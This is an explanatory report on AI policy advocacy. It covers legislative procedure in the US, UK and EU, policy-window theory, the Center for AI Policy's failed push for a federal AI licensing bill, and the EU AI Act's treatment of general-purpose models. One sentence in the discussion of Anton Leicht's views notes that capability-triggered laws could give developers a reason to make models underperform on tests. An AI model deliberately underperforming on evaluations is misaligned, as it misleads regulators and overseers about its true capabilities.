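# AI advocacy and the slow pace of legislation: when to push, and how to spread the effort

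## How laws are made and what a policy window is

AI advocacy is organised work to persuade governments to pass laws or rules on artificial intelligence. Advocates include researchers at policy institutes, campaign staff at charities, lobbyists and volunteers who write to their representatives. Some want modest measures, such as requiring companies to report safety incidents, while others want a ban on the most powerful systems. AI companies also lobby, sometimes against the bills these advocates support.

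Groups that want governments to act on AI disagree about timing. Some hold that laws take years and pass only in rare openings, so advocates should draft their proposals, get to know the right officials and wait. Others say that AI is developing too fast to wait, and that advocates can create openings themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on how a bill becomes law and at which stages it can fail.

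### A US federal bill, from introduction to rule

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and only their members can introduce bills. An outside group that drafts a bill therefore needs a member to sponsor it.

After a bill is introduced, it goes to a committee, a panel of members who specialise in its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and that the chair has the chief say over which ones get attention. The chair may call a hearing, where witnesses discuss the bill's strengths and weaknesses, but the markup matters more, because that is when the committee votes on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda, and most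 bills get no further than committee.

In the House, leaders of the majority party decide which of the surviving bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but needs a two-thirds vote. Otherwise they ask the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set terms for a longer debate. A simple majority can then pass the bill.

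Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where on most questions no rule lets a simple majority end debate and force a vote. Senators who oppose a bill can keep talking, or threaten to, a tactic called a filibuster. The faster way to take up a bill is by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks to begin and the chamber can do so at once unless even one senator objects. Senators often warn their party leader in advance that they will object, which is called placing a hold on the bill.

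If a senator objects, supporters can still try to pass the bill through a slower process called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion to limit debate, and the chamber votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (usually 60 of the 100 senators), up to 30 more hours of debate follow before the final vote. Supporters may have to do this once to take up the bill and again to bring it to a final vote. So 41 senators can block most bills, and a single senator can make one take much more floor time. That extra time may be enough to stop a bill that the leadership does not consider urgent.

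Both chambers must then agree on identical text. Often the second chamber accepts the first chamber's text, but it can also send back an alternative, or members of both chambers can negotiate a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and the Congressional Research Service calls successful overrides rare. All of this has to happen within a two-year Congress. The current one ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill unfinished by then lapses, so its sponsor has to reintroduce it and start over.

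Signature is often not the end either. Many laws state a duty in general terms and direct a government agency to write the details. The agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes comments from the public and issues a final version, which opponents can then challenge in court. (Agencies and presidents can also act under laws that already exist, for instance through executive orders.)

Because a bill can fail at so many stages, advocates look for a must-pass bill to which members can attach their provisions. A legislature has to pass such a bill each year or by a deadline, as with the annual US defence bill. This tactic is easier in the Senate, where amendments usually need not concern the subject of the bill, than in the House, where the rules normally require that they do. An attached provision moves on the larger bill's timetable, though negotiators can still drop it late in the process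 with little public debate.

### States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Most US state legislatures have two chambers, like Congress, and the governor can veto bills. Few states let a minority of the upper chamber block bills the way the US Senate does, and many legislatures meet for only part of the year, so a bill often passes or dies within months. Congress can later pass a national law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption.

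In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so a bill that ministers adopt usually passes. The unelected House of Lords can in most cases only delay it, for about a year. A bill from an ordinary member seldom becomes law without the government's goodwill. Such bills are debated on only a few Fridays a year, and when debating time runs out, a single member can stop one by calling "object". British campaigns therefore direct much of their effort at ministers.

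In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, both amend the proposal and must agree on one text. On most subjects the Council decides by a weighted majority, so no single government can veto a law. EU laws often take effect in stages, months or years after adoption.

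### Kingdon's windows

None of these procedures explains why a legislature takes up one problem and ignores another for a decade. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an answer in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his theory as three separate streams of activity. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and worked-out solutions that people inside and outside government develop. The political stream consists of elections, public mood, interest-group pressure and changes of personnel.

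A policy window is a short period when the streams meet: a problem has attention, a proposal is ready and politicians are willing to act. A law or rule can then pass, which makes major change possible. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time and money linking a favoured solution to a current problem.

Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to a death, and the story fills the news for two weeks. If a workable bill on chatbot safety already exists, and a committee chair wants a popular cause before an election, the bill may advance. If nobody has drafted one, attention will probably have shifted elsewhere before anyone does. Advocates therefore have reason to pre-position, which means drafting proposals and building relationships before a crisis.

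Attention alone does not reliably lead to new policy. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that crises and accidents do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the event's causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. A warning shot, meaning an AI incident that alarms politicians without being catastrophic, may therefore not open a window for AI legislation.

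Later scholars also split Kingdon's window in two. In Nicole Herweg and colleagues' version, an agenda window produces a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether it passes. Vetoes and party numbers matter most in the decision window. The split fits the US Senate well because an issue can have hearings, headlines and a finished bill and still lack 60 votes.

### Long stillness and sudden change

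Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked instead why so many areas of policy hardly change for years. In their 1993 account, known as punctuated equilibrium, policy stays still for long periods and then shifts suddenly. During the still periods, a settled group of officials and interests controls how people define an issue and who gets a hearing on it. They called this arrangement a policy monopoly. Change can come quickly once newcomers break in.

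Although an average year brings little change, which seems to favor patience, the same research describes people who did not wait. Signé reports Baumgartner and Jones's work on "venue shopping", in which campaigners who are blocked in one institution take the issue to another, from the local level to the federal one or from a legislature to the courts. Livia Johannesson and Martin Qvist found that some policy entrepreneurs reshape the decision process. One method is to advance a plan in small steps, so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the whole.

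It is less certain that public campaigning on AI can do the same. Daniel Schiff's 2024 study found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. That is discouraging for groups that argue mainly about safety or moral responsibility, although the study tested only social media. Opponents can also influence the agenda. Shaleen Khanal and colleagues describe large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that can promote some problems over others and fund both lobbying and research.

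The theory's terms are loosely defined, which is a weakness that matters for the dispute about timing. DeLeo and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that researchers in this tradition use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. If nobody can say beforehand what counts as an open window, people will tend to recognise one only after a law has passed, and every success will look like good timing. Kingdon's account gives advocates a useful checklist (is there a problem people care about, a draft, a willing majority?) but no estimate of how likely a window is to open this year.

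### Three meanings of "slow"

People who call legislation slow may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

People who call legislation slow may mean that each bill takes long to pass. Committee work, floor time and negotiation between chambers take months, but the steps can be short when nobody resists. For example, the Senate can take up and pass a bill in a day by unanimous consent. Advocates can reduce this kind of delay by attaching their proposal to a must-pass bill, narrowing its text or making a deal with the likely objector.

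People who call legislation slow may mean that openings to pass a bill are rare. On this view, a bill spends most of the time between first draft and signature waiting, so that time is a poor measure of how long the work took. An advocate can prepare for the next opening or try to create one. Most of the disagreement between patient and impatient advocates is about this sense of "slow".

People who call legislation slow may mean that laws take a long time to take effect after they pass, because the text sets a distant start date, an agency has to write regulations, or a court suspends the rules. In that case, passing the law sooner helps only partly, and how it is drafted matters more. A duty that applies directly from a fixed date requires less work from an agency than one that depends on future regulations.

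### The pace of AI

AI technology moves quickly by comparison. One common measure of its progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours.

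METR (2026) wrote in January that, in its original data for 2019 to 2025, the length of task the best models could complete (their "time horizon") doubled around every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it was doubling every four months, and that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. At that four-month rate, time horizons grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold over a two-year Congress. A bill that took a full Congress to pass would, by the time it was signed, apply to very different systems from those its sponsor had in mind.

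The trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

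In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that a time horizon of a day does not mean that a model works alone for a day, or that an employer can hand over any day-long job. METR added that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

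Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's.

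Even if capability could be measured perfectly, the doubling figure alone would not show that advocates must hurry. An eightfold longer horizon does not mean eight times the danger, and some laws go out of date faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents can stay useful as models change, but a list of named risks or a fixed technical threshold may be out of date before the first inspection. The figure does undercut the assumption that a delay of two or three years matters little because the problem will look much the same afterwards.

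### The two questions in dispute

People disagree about whether advocates should push before a policy window opens. Supporters of pushing early argue that nobody can forecast when a window will open, and that an early attempt can find sponsors, expose drafting errors and get people discussing an idea. Sceptics answer that a failed bill uses up staff time, money and goodwill, and may teach legislators that the issue is a losing one. The answer depends mainly on whether a failure today raises or lowers the chance of success at the next window, which Kingdon's theory doesn't address.

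The other question is how to divide effort among Congress, the states, agencies, and foreign legislatures, and between large and small requests within each. A long shot is a campaign that is unlikely to succeed but would change a great deal if it did, such as one for an international ban on AI far more capable than people. An easy win is a modest policy change with a good chance of being adopted, such as more money for a government office that tests AI models. A group with ten staff cannot pursue everything, and a group that pursues only easy wins may succeed every year without reducing the risk it was set up to address.

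## The Center for AI Policy's push for a federal law, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was an advocacy group in Washington that tried to persuade Congress to regulate the most capable AI systems. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it closed two years later when its money ran out. In its launch announcement, CAIP contrasted itself with organisations that develop ideas and save up influence for later. It wanted to pass a law during "this policy window", and it told policymakers openly that it was motivated by the risk of human extinction.

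CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, also wrote down why he thought advocates should not wait and how long he expected a law to take. Few advocates have been so specific, and his dates make the argument for urgency easier to check.

### The model bill

CAIP's most ambitious product was a complete draft law for members of Congress to introduce. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced the first version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on April 9, 2024. The draft would have created a federal agency to decide whether companies could train and deploy powerful AI systems.

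In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, using computing power as a first rough test. A system reached the second tier if its final training run took at least 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its developer would then have to register the training plan in advance and test the system every month for dangerous abilities. If the system scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, it would move up to the third tier, high concern, and the developer would have to stop training.

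The developer of a high-concern system would need four permits, one each for the hardware, training the model, possessing the trained model and deploying it. Three randomly chosen officials would rule on each application within 60 days. Makers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasting systems, could instead fill in a form less than two pages long. The agency would have 12 months to define a top tier of extremely dangerous systems and 30 months to write the conditions for deploying them.

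Under the proposal, anyone who knowingly trained a system after the agency refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Developers would in most cases have to pay for harm their systems caused, even if they had not been careless. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, suspend permits and seize models. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe replied to a critic that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

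Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permits an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz liked the bill's aims but thought the 10^24 threshold too low and the agency's discretion too wide. Officials could weigh an applicant's reputation, so they might refuse a permit to a developer who met every written requirement, and a hostile administration could use that power to shut out newcomers. He also concluded that no developer could meet the criteria while publishing a high-concern model for anyone to download and alter. Supporters of open models would therefore fight the bill whatever its details.

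The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a second version of its bill, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29, 2025. By then Republicans controlled Congress, and CAIP had rewritten it to rely more on private auditors and less on federal officials. The bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. The rest would need an independent auditor to certify that their safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review each audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The new version kept the emergency powers and the liability rules, and it set security standards for large data centres.

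Even this version was unlikely to succeed, since no federal law required AI developers to test for catastrophic risks. CAIP did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff had found that congressional aides responded to that idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

### Meetings, money and closure

Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIP registered its first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. CAIP had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress, and it held 406 meetings with congressional offices over its two years. It also ran briefings on subjects such as AI in education, and in February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff.

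Meetings are a measure of effort rather than influence, but Green-Lowe could point to some results. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own AI bills. None of those bills passed, and CAIP kept the offices' names confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. Several offices also invited CAIP to suggest provisions for the year's two must-pass bills, on defence and on government spending, and it submitted fifteen.

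Its own bill made little progress. A forum notice, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quoted Politico as saying that the draft had no congressional sponsor, and a year later Green-Lowe was still explaining to donors why it lacked a powerful one. Congress had also become less alarmed. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, describes how IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign that Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz joined. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he said that being scared was not enough and that a law would need to name the harm it was meant to stop.

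Modest bills stalled too. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the newsletter issue that announced CAIP's closure, Kraus lists eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. One would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Another would have improved the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, at a cost of $5 million. Since even bills this small did not pass, the ambition of CAIP's own draft was probably not the only obstacle. Green-Lowe blamed a Congress distracted by wars, leadership fights and an election.

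CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe's difficulty was finding people to hire. The staff reached ten in January 2025. CAIP's funding fell by more than half that year, and Green-Lowe listed eight funders and donors who had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, one of the largest in the field. In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs. A public appeal did not raise enough, and CAIP stopped its work.

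Accounts differ on why the funding stopped. Green-Lowe said that none of the funders had offered a specific criticism. After reviewing the closure, a former employee blamed CAIP's own mistakes more than before: it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members after disagreements about direction. The employee also thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy and preferred to fund research.

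The closure is weak evidence about whether early advocacy works, because the money ran out before any committee took up the bill. It does not show whether Congress would have rejected the proposal or whether a better-run group could have kept going. CAIP did, however, fail at its original goal of passing a law in the window that followed ChatGPT. The case also shows a practical weakness in pre-positioning. Drafts and relationships are useful only if someone is still employed to use them when a window opens, and CAIP depended on grants that could stop within a year.

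A year after CAIP closed, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). The government would license independent auditors, who would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found for a possible emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). CAIP's bill also centered on audits and emergency powers, but many groups had proposed audits, and nothing in the public record shows that the sponsors drew on CAIP's draft.

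### Three reasons for waiting, and Green-Lowe's answers

By May 2025 CAIP no longer expected to pass its bill soon. Green-Lowe wanted congressional offices to know the proposal well enough to use it when public pressure or an AI disaster moved them to act. He believed that advocates had already missed one such chance in spring 2023, when warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alarmed Congress. At the time, the AI safety movement had neither a draft bill nor the contacts to promote one. Green-Lowe disagreed with people who wanted to spend the next few years mainly on research. As he understood it, their reasons were that nobody yet knew which policies would help, how to advocate for them, or where to find enough experienced people.

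Green-Lowe answered that advocates already knew enough about policy to start. A company that releases a dangerous model gets most of the profit but pays for only part of the damage, so its chief executive has reason to hurry. Almost any rule that makes the company check first with somebody else, such as an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or an employee legally protected from retaliation, would be an improvement. He thought advocates could conclude that some regulation was better than none without knowing when superintelligence would arrive.

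He also responded to concerns that such rules might backfire. Companies would not move abroad, he argued, because they already pay high rents and taxes to stay near their staff in places like Silicon Valley. Small rivals would not go out of business, because a developer that can afford $1 billion for training can afford $1 million for an audit. And even if a law became obsolete in a few years, it would have protected the public until then.

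These answers work better for light rules than for CAIP's own bill. A requirement to get a second opinion is hard to object to, but a federal office with the power to refuse deployment can make serious mistakes, either by blocking safe systems or by approving dangerous ones. Defending the permits requires showing that the office would judge well, which Mowshowitz doubted.

Some people fear that unskilled advocates will offend politicians or tie AI safety to one party. Green-Lowe thought ordinary courtesy would prevent offence. To keep the issue from becoming partisan, he recommended about four hours of training per person, and sponsors from both parties for every bill. He said advocates learn by dealing with politicians, and compared them to doctors, who cannot learn to treat children only by writing journal articles. Beginners could practise on less controversial bills or in state politics.

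Green-Lowe also thought that waiting would not help advocates avoid opposition, because companies were sure to notice a safety bill during the months it took to pass. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at four companies: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. A reader objected that the count exaggerated the gap between the two sides. Outside lobbyists serve many clients, and in 2024 several from one firm had worked for both OpenAI and an AI safety group. Company teams also spend much of their time on privacy or competition law. Green-Lowe agreed that the figure was a poor measure of influence and said he had meant only that at least one of the 299 would notice the bill.

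Broader counts have the same problem. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, but the work they reported could involve anything from data centres to driverless cars. Some totals in Public Citizen's earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted the same person once for each client.

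Green-Lowe's limited claim still holds, since even thirty lobbyists would have noticed. But the amount of opposition isn't necessarily fixed, because how hard companies fight probably depends on what a bill requires of them and whether they have already organised against an earlier one.

Green-Lowe thought more money would solve the shortage of experienced people. Professionals with families and mortgages would not leave secure jobs for a group with six months of funding, but he thought they would join one with funding committed for several years. Recruiters could find them for about 20% of a year's salary, and training could produce more advocates and managers. CAIP's record is partly evidence against his view, because it had money in 2024 and still hired people who did not fit. He would reply that he had done the recruiting himself, on an uncertain budget, alongside several other jobs.

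### The road to 2027 or 2030

Green-Lowe's last argument was that a law takes so long that advocates have no time to lose. He began with a bill that already had passionate support from both parties when a member introduced it in May 2025, and added up the steps:

1. Congress passes the bill in six to nine months at the very least, which means between November 2025 and February 2026.
2. The agency responsible spends several months hiring staff.
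3. The staff spend several months drafting regulations.
4. Companies get a few more months to comply before the regulations apply.

He estimated that this process would end around October 2027, 29 months after it began. Congress would take six to nine of those months and the agency the other 20 to 23.

However, no bill had that kind of support. Green-Lowe thought that if donors immediately funded several large advocacy groups, those groups might need three years to build an effective mass movement. That would move the start to May 2028 and the finish to 2030.

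Green-Lowe's three years are a guess, for which he gave no precedent. In practice, people can introduce a bill, hold hearings and win over sponsors while the movement is still growing, so adding the full three years overstates the wait. A disaster could also shorten it. Green-Lowe named the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis as events that made unlikely laws possible.

In another respect the estimate may be too short. Six to nine months was his minimum for a popular bill, and popular bills often wait much longer. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) welcomed a Senate committee's approval of four AI bills in July 2024, and the following spring it was still hoping that members would reintroduce some of them in the new Congress. He also set aside no time for lawsuits, although Duffield's objection suggests that someone would have sued over the permits. The 2024 version of CAIP's bill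 allowed even more time for one part, giving the agency 30 months to write deployment conditions for the most dangerous systems. If the agency had started in early 2026, it might not have finished them until mid-2028.

Most of the 29 months come from CAIP's choice to draft a bill creating a new office, which would need time to hire experts and write rules. A narrower law can skip those steps. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists one AI law enacted that year, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The tracker lists May 19, 2025 as both the date the president signed the law and the date it took effect. Prosecutors could bring cases without waiting for an agency to write regulations.

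AI would also change a great deal while such a law was on its way. Over 29 months, METR's time horizon would grow about 18-fold at the older seven-month doubling rate, and about 150-fold at the four-month rate of late 2026. For this reason, CAIP's bill let its proposed agency revise the technical thresholds. This made the bill more durable but also widened the agency's discretion, which critics disliked.

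### Leicht's case that the push came too early

Anton Leicht, a researcher who works on the politics of AI, makes the most developed argument on the other side. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) looked back at the two years after ChatGPT and concluded that advocates had attempted more than the policy window allowed. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047. The incoming Trump administration was likely to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, and passing the EU's AI Act had used up a lot of goodwill. Of the places he reviewed, only the United Kingdom seemed to be keeping most of its commitments. Leicht doubted that the advocates' work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

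He thought it had done harm in two ways. First, advocates had to describe dangers that did not yet exist, and busy officials remembered the alarming scenarios better than the qualifications. When tests then suggested that AI at the time gave little help with making biological weapons, groups that had stressed that danger lost credibility. Second, advocates had provoked an opposition. The people who fought SB 1047 now knew each other and knew which arguments worked, so they could return quickly to fight the next bill. The veto could plausibly have hurt later bills in this way, but California's subsequent record would have to show whether it did.

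Green-Lowe had read Leicht and disagreed. He wrote that if advocates had warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, people would have asked whether they meant it. He also argued that any bill that puts serious duties on large companies will meet opposition whenever it appears, so SB 1047 only revealed opposition that already existed. He is partly right, since companies would have objected in any year. But opponents need time to gain allies, form habits and test slogans, and an early fight gives them a chance to do so. It gives advocates the same chance, and neither writer could measure which side learns more.

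Leicht instead proposed building institutions first. Governments had set up AI safety institutes, which test models and advise officials, with little resistance from industry, and he expected their recommendations to carry weight at the next chance to pass legislation. This route was riskier than it looked. In February 2025 CAIP was already responding to reports of mass layoffs at the US institute's parent agency. The institute survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. More than a year later, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, House members were drafting a bill to give it a basis in law and its own funding.

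Leicht also acknowledged that his argument assumes AI becomes dangerous gradually, with smaller accidents along the way that alert politicians. If capabilities jump suddenly, the early opportunity may have been the only one, and advocates should have pushed harder.

In July 2025, Leicht also argued in *A Moving Target* that nobody knew enough about advanced AI to write comprehensive rules for it. The EU first aimed its AI Act at particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers soon began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which made the training thresholds a poor guide. SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same problem. Investment in chips does not reveal what kind of system will come next, because the same chips serve many purposes. Effects on jobs and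 growth are easier to observe, but they may appear too late.

He considered two ways around the problem and thought neither was adequate. The first was to pass rules that suit any kind of AI, such as duties to report incidents. These are worth having, but they seem too weak for the danger that advocates describe, and a politician who wants to lead on an issue needs a solution that matches the size of the problem. The second was to pass a law that takes effect only when AI passes some test. If the test is vague, companies can't tell whether the law covers them, and if it is precise, developers have a reason to make their models underperform. Legislators also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

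Leicht supported transparency rules and better-equipped agencies, and he opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because governments might need to act quickly. He wanted advocates to work out better comprehensive proposals before campaigning for them.

An article in The Dispatch makes the general case for patience by comparing regulation to a real option, a finance term for the right to make a decision later. Waiting is valuable when a choice is hard to undo and new information is on its way. Federal laws are hard to undo, which supports waiting. But waiting also has to do little harm, and Leicht's own analysis suggests that the useful information might arrive only with the damage. Green-Lowe similarly argued that if technology keeps speeding up, writing a law that lasts will be no easier in three years than it is today. That weakens the case for putting off every rule, but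 a detailed permit system could still target the wrong thing.

### Starting early or finding a faster route

The time it takes to pass a law is a reason to start early only if the law can still take effect in time. If dangerous systems are five years away and a law takes 29 months, an advocate who begins now has some slack, which shrinks with every month of delay. If dangerous systems are two years away, even a bill with massive support would take effect too late, and the same effort might do more good elsewhere.

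Green-Lowe cited forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 as a reason for haste, yet he expected regulations that did not already have support to take effect in 2030. His main strategy would therefore fail if the forecasts were right, unless a crisis sped it up, but starting at once made sense if the forecasts were several years too early. He added that even before superintelligence arrived, companies might become too powerful or too important to the armed forces to regulate, which would make the deadline earlier still.

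He stayed with Congress because only Congress could reliably overrule the largest companies, and because it rarely repeals its own laws, whereas President Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order as soon as he took office. Congress could also override state laws, and a single company could ignore a voluntary standard. In effect, he accepted a slower route to get a more durable result. That makes sense for somebody who expects the danger in the 2030s, but somebody who expects it in two years would get more protection from an executive order that lasts two years than from a permanent law that takes five years to pass.

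Smaller requests can also move faster. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills on frontier AI. It found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

Some parts of CAIP's programme could have taken effect sooner than others. The permits needed an office with experts who could judge an audit, and hiring them would have taken months however the bill was drafted. Whistleblower protections could have applied from the day they were signed into law, and Congress could have passed them as a rider on the defence bill. An advocate short of time could ask for the faster parts first and leave the permits for a later bill, at the risk that Congress would then consider the subject closed.

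## The EU AI Act, a slow law amended on the way

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to become law. The European Commission's original proposal put no duties on the makers of general-purpose models (AI models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT). Governments and members of the European Parliament added such duties during the legislative process, with campaigners urging them on. Unlike CAIP, which wrote its own bill and then looked for a sponsor, the advocates in Brussels did not need one because the Commission had already started the process.

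### Five years from proposal to enforcement

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official history of the bill.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 6, 2022 | The Council agrees its position | 19 |
| June 14, 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 25 |
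| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 31 |
| March 13, 2024 | Parliament approves the Act, 523 to 46 | 34 |
| May 21, 2024 | The Council approves the Act | 37 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

Much of the early delay came from procedure rather than from any one opponent. A May 2022 progress report from the Council of the EU describes a working group of national officials going through 85 articles under three successive presidencies. The presidency, which chairs the Council's meetings, passes to a different country every six months. In Parliament, two committees shared the lead and three more had a say. The European Central Bank took eight weeks to give its opinion.

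The slow pace frustrates anyone who wants a law quickly, but it also kept the text open to amendment for 31 months, and ChatGPT came out partway through.

### A gap in the first draft

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no specific use until someone builds a product on it, so its developer could escape the duties. The Mozilla Foundation said the draft effectively exempted such developers from several requirements, and it joined researchers from the AI Now Institute and elsewhere in a brief against this gap.

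At first the Council wanted to write the exemption into the law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records a draft article from November 2021 that left general-purpose AI (GPAI) outside the Act unless somebody combined it with a high-risk application. On May 13, 2022, the French presidency replaced that article with text that gave some of the high-risk duties to developers whose general-purpose systems might end up in high-risk uses, and required them to help companies that built on their systems to comply. The new text appears in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

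One of the groups asking for this was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its first paper on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), came out less than four months after the Commission's proposal. In May 2022, FLI argued that general-purpose software could spread into new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts", as quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022). It concluded that this Act should cover such software by default. It also wanted developers to share responsibility for safety, so that the burden would not fall only on EU companies.

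The French presidency gave a similar reason for its text, namely a fair division of duties between developers and the firms that use their systems. But the paper and the French text appeared in the same month, and the Council's progress report does not mention FLI, so the similarity does not prove that FLI persuaded anyone.

Ten civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, joined the campaign in October 2022. Their letter, described in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), asked for duties that would apply before a system reached the market. They pointed out that only a handful of companies made such systems, all of them rich enough to comply.

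OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. The Council adopted its position the following week. That position applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to settle the hard details later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes this postponement as what the technology companies had lobbied for.

Parliament had not yet fixed its position, so it could still react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would label many harmless activities high-risk. The June text dropped the label and created separate duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and which others can adapt. Their developers would have to set out the foreseeable risks to health, safety,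 rights and democracy. Makers of chatbots and image generators would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

### Companies and governments push back

The fullest account of the opposition is *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying but bases much of the account on documents it obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that rules should address the risk of applications and not the technology, and OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. That approach would put the duties on whoever built a product with the model. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, and later took this back. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Companies also met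 senior Commission officials far more often than civil society did.

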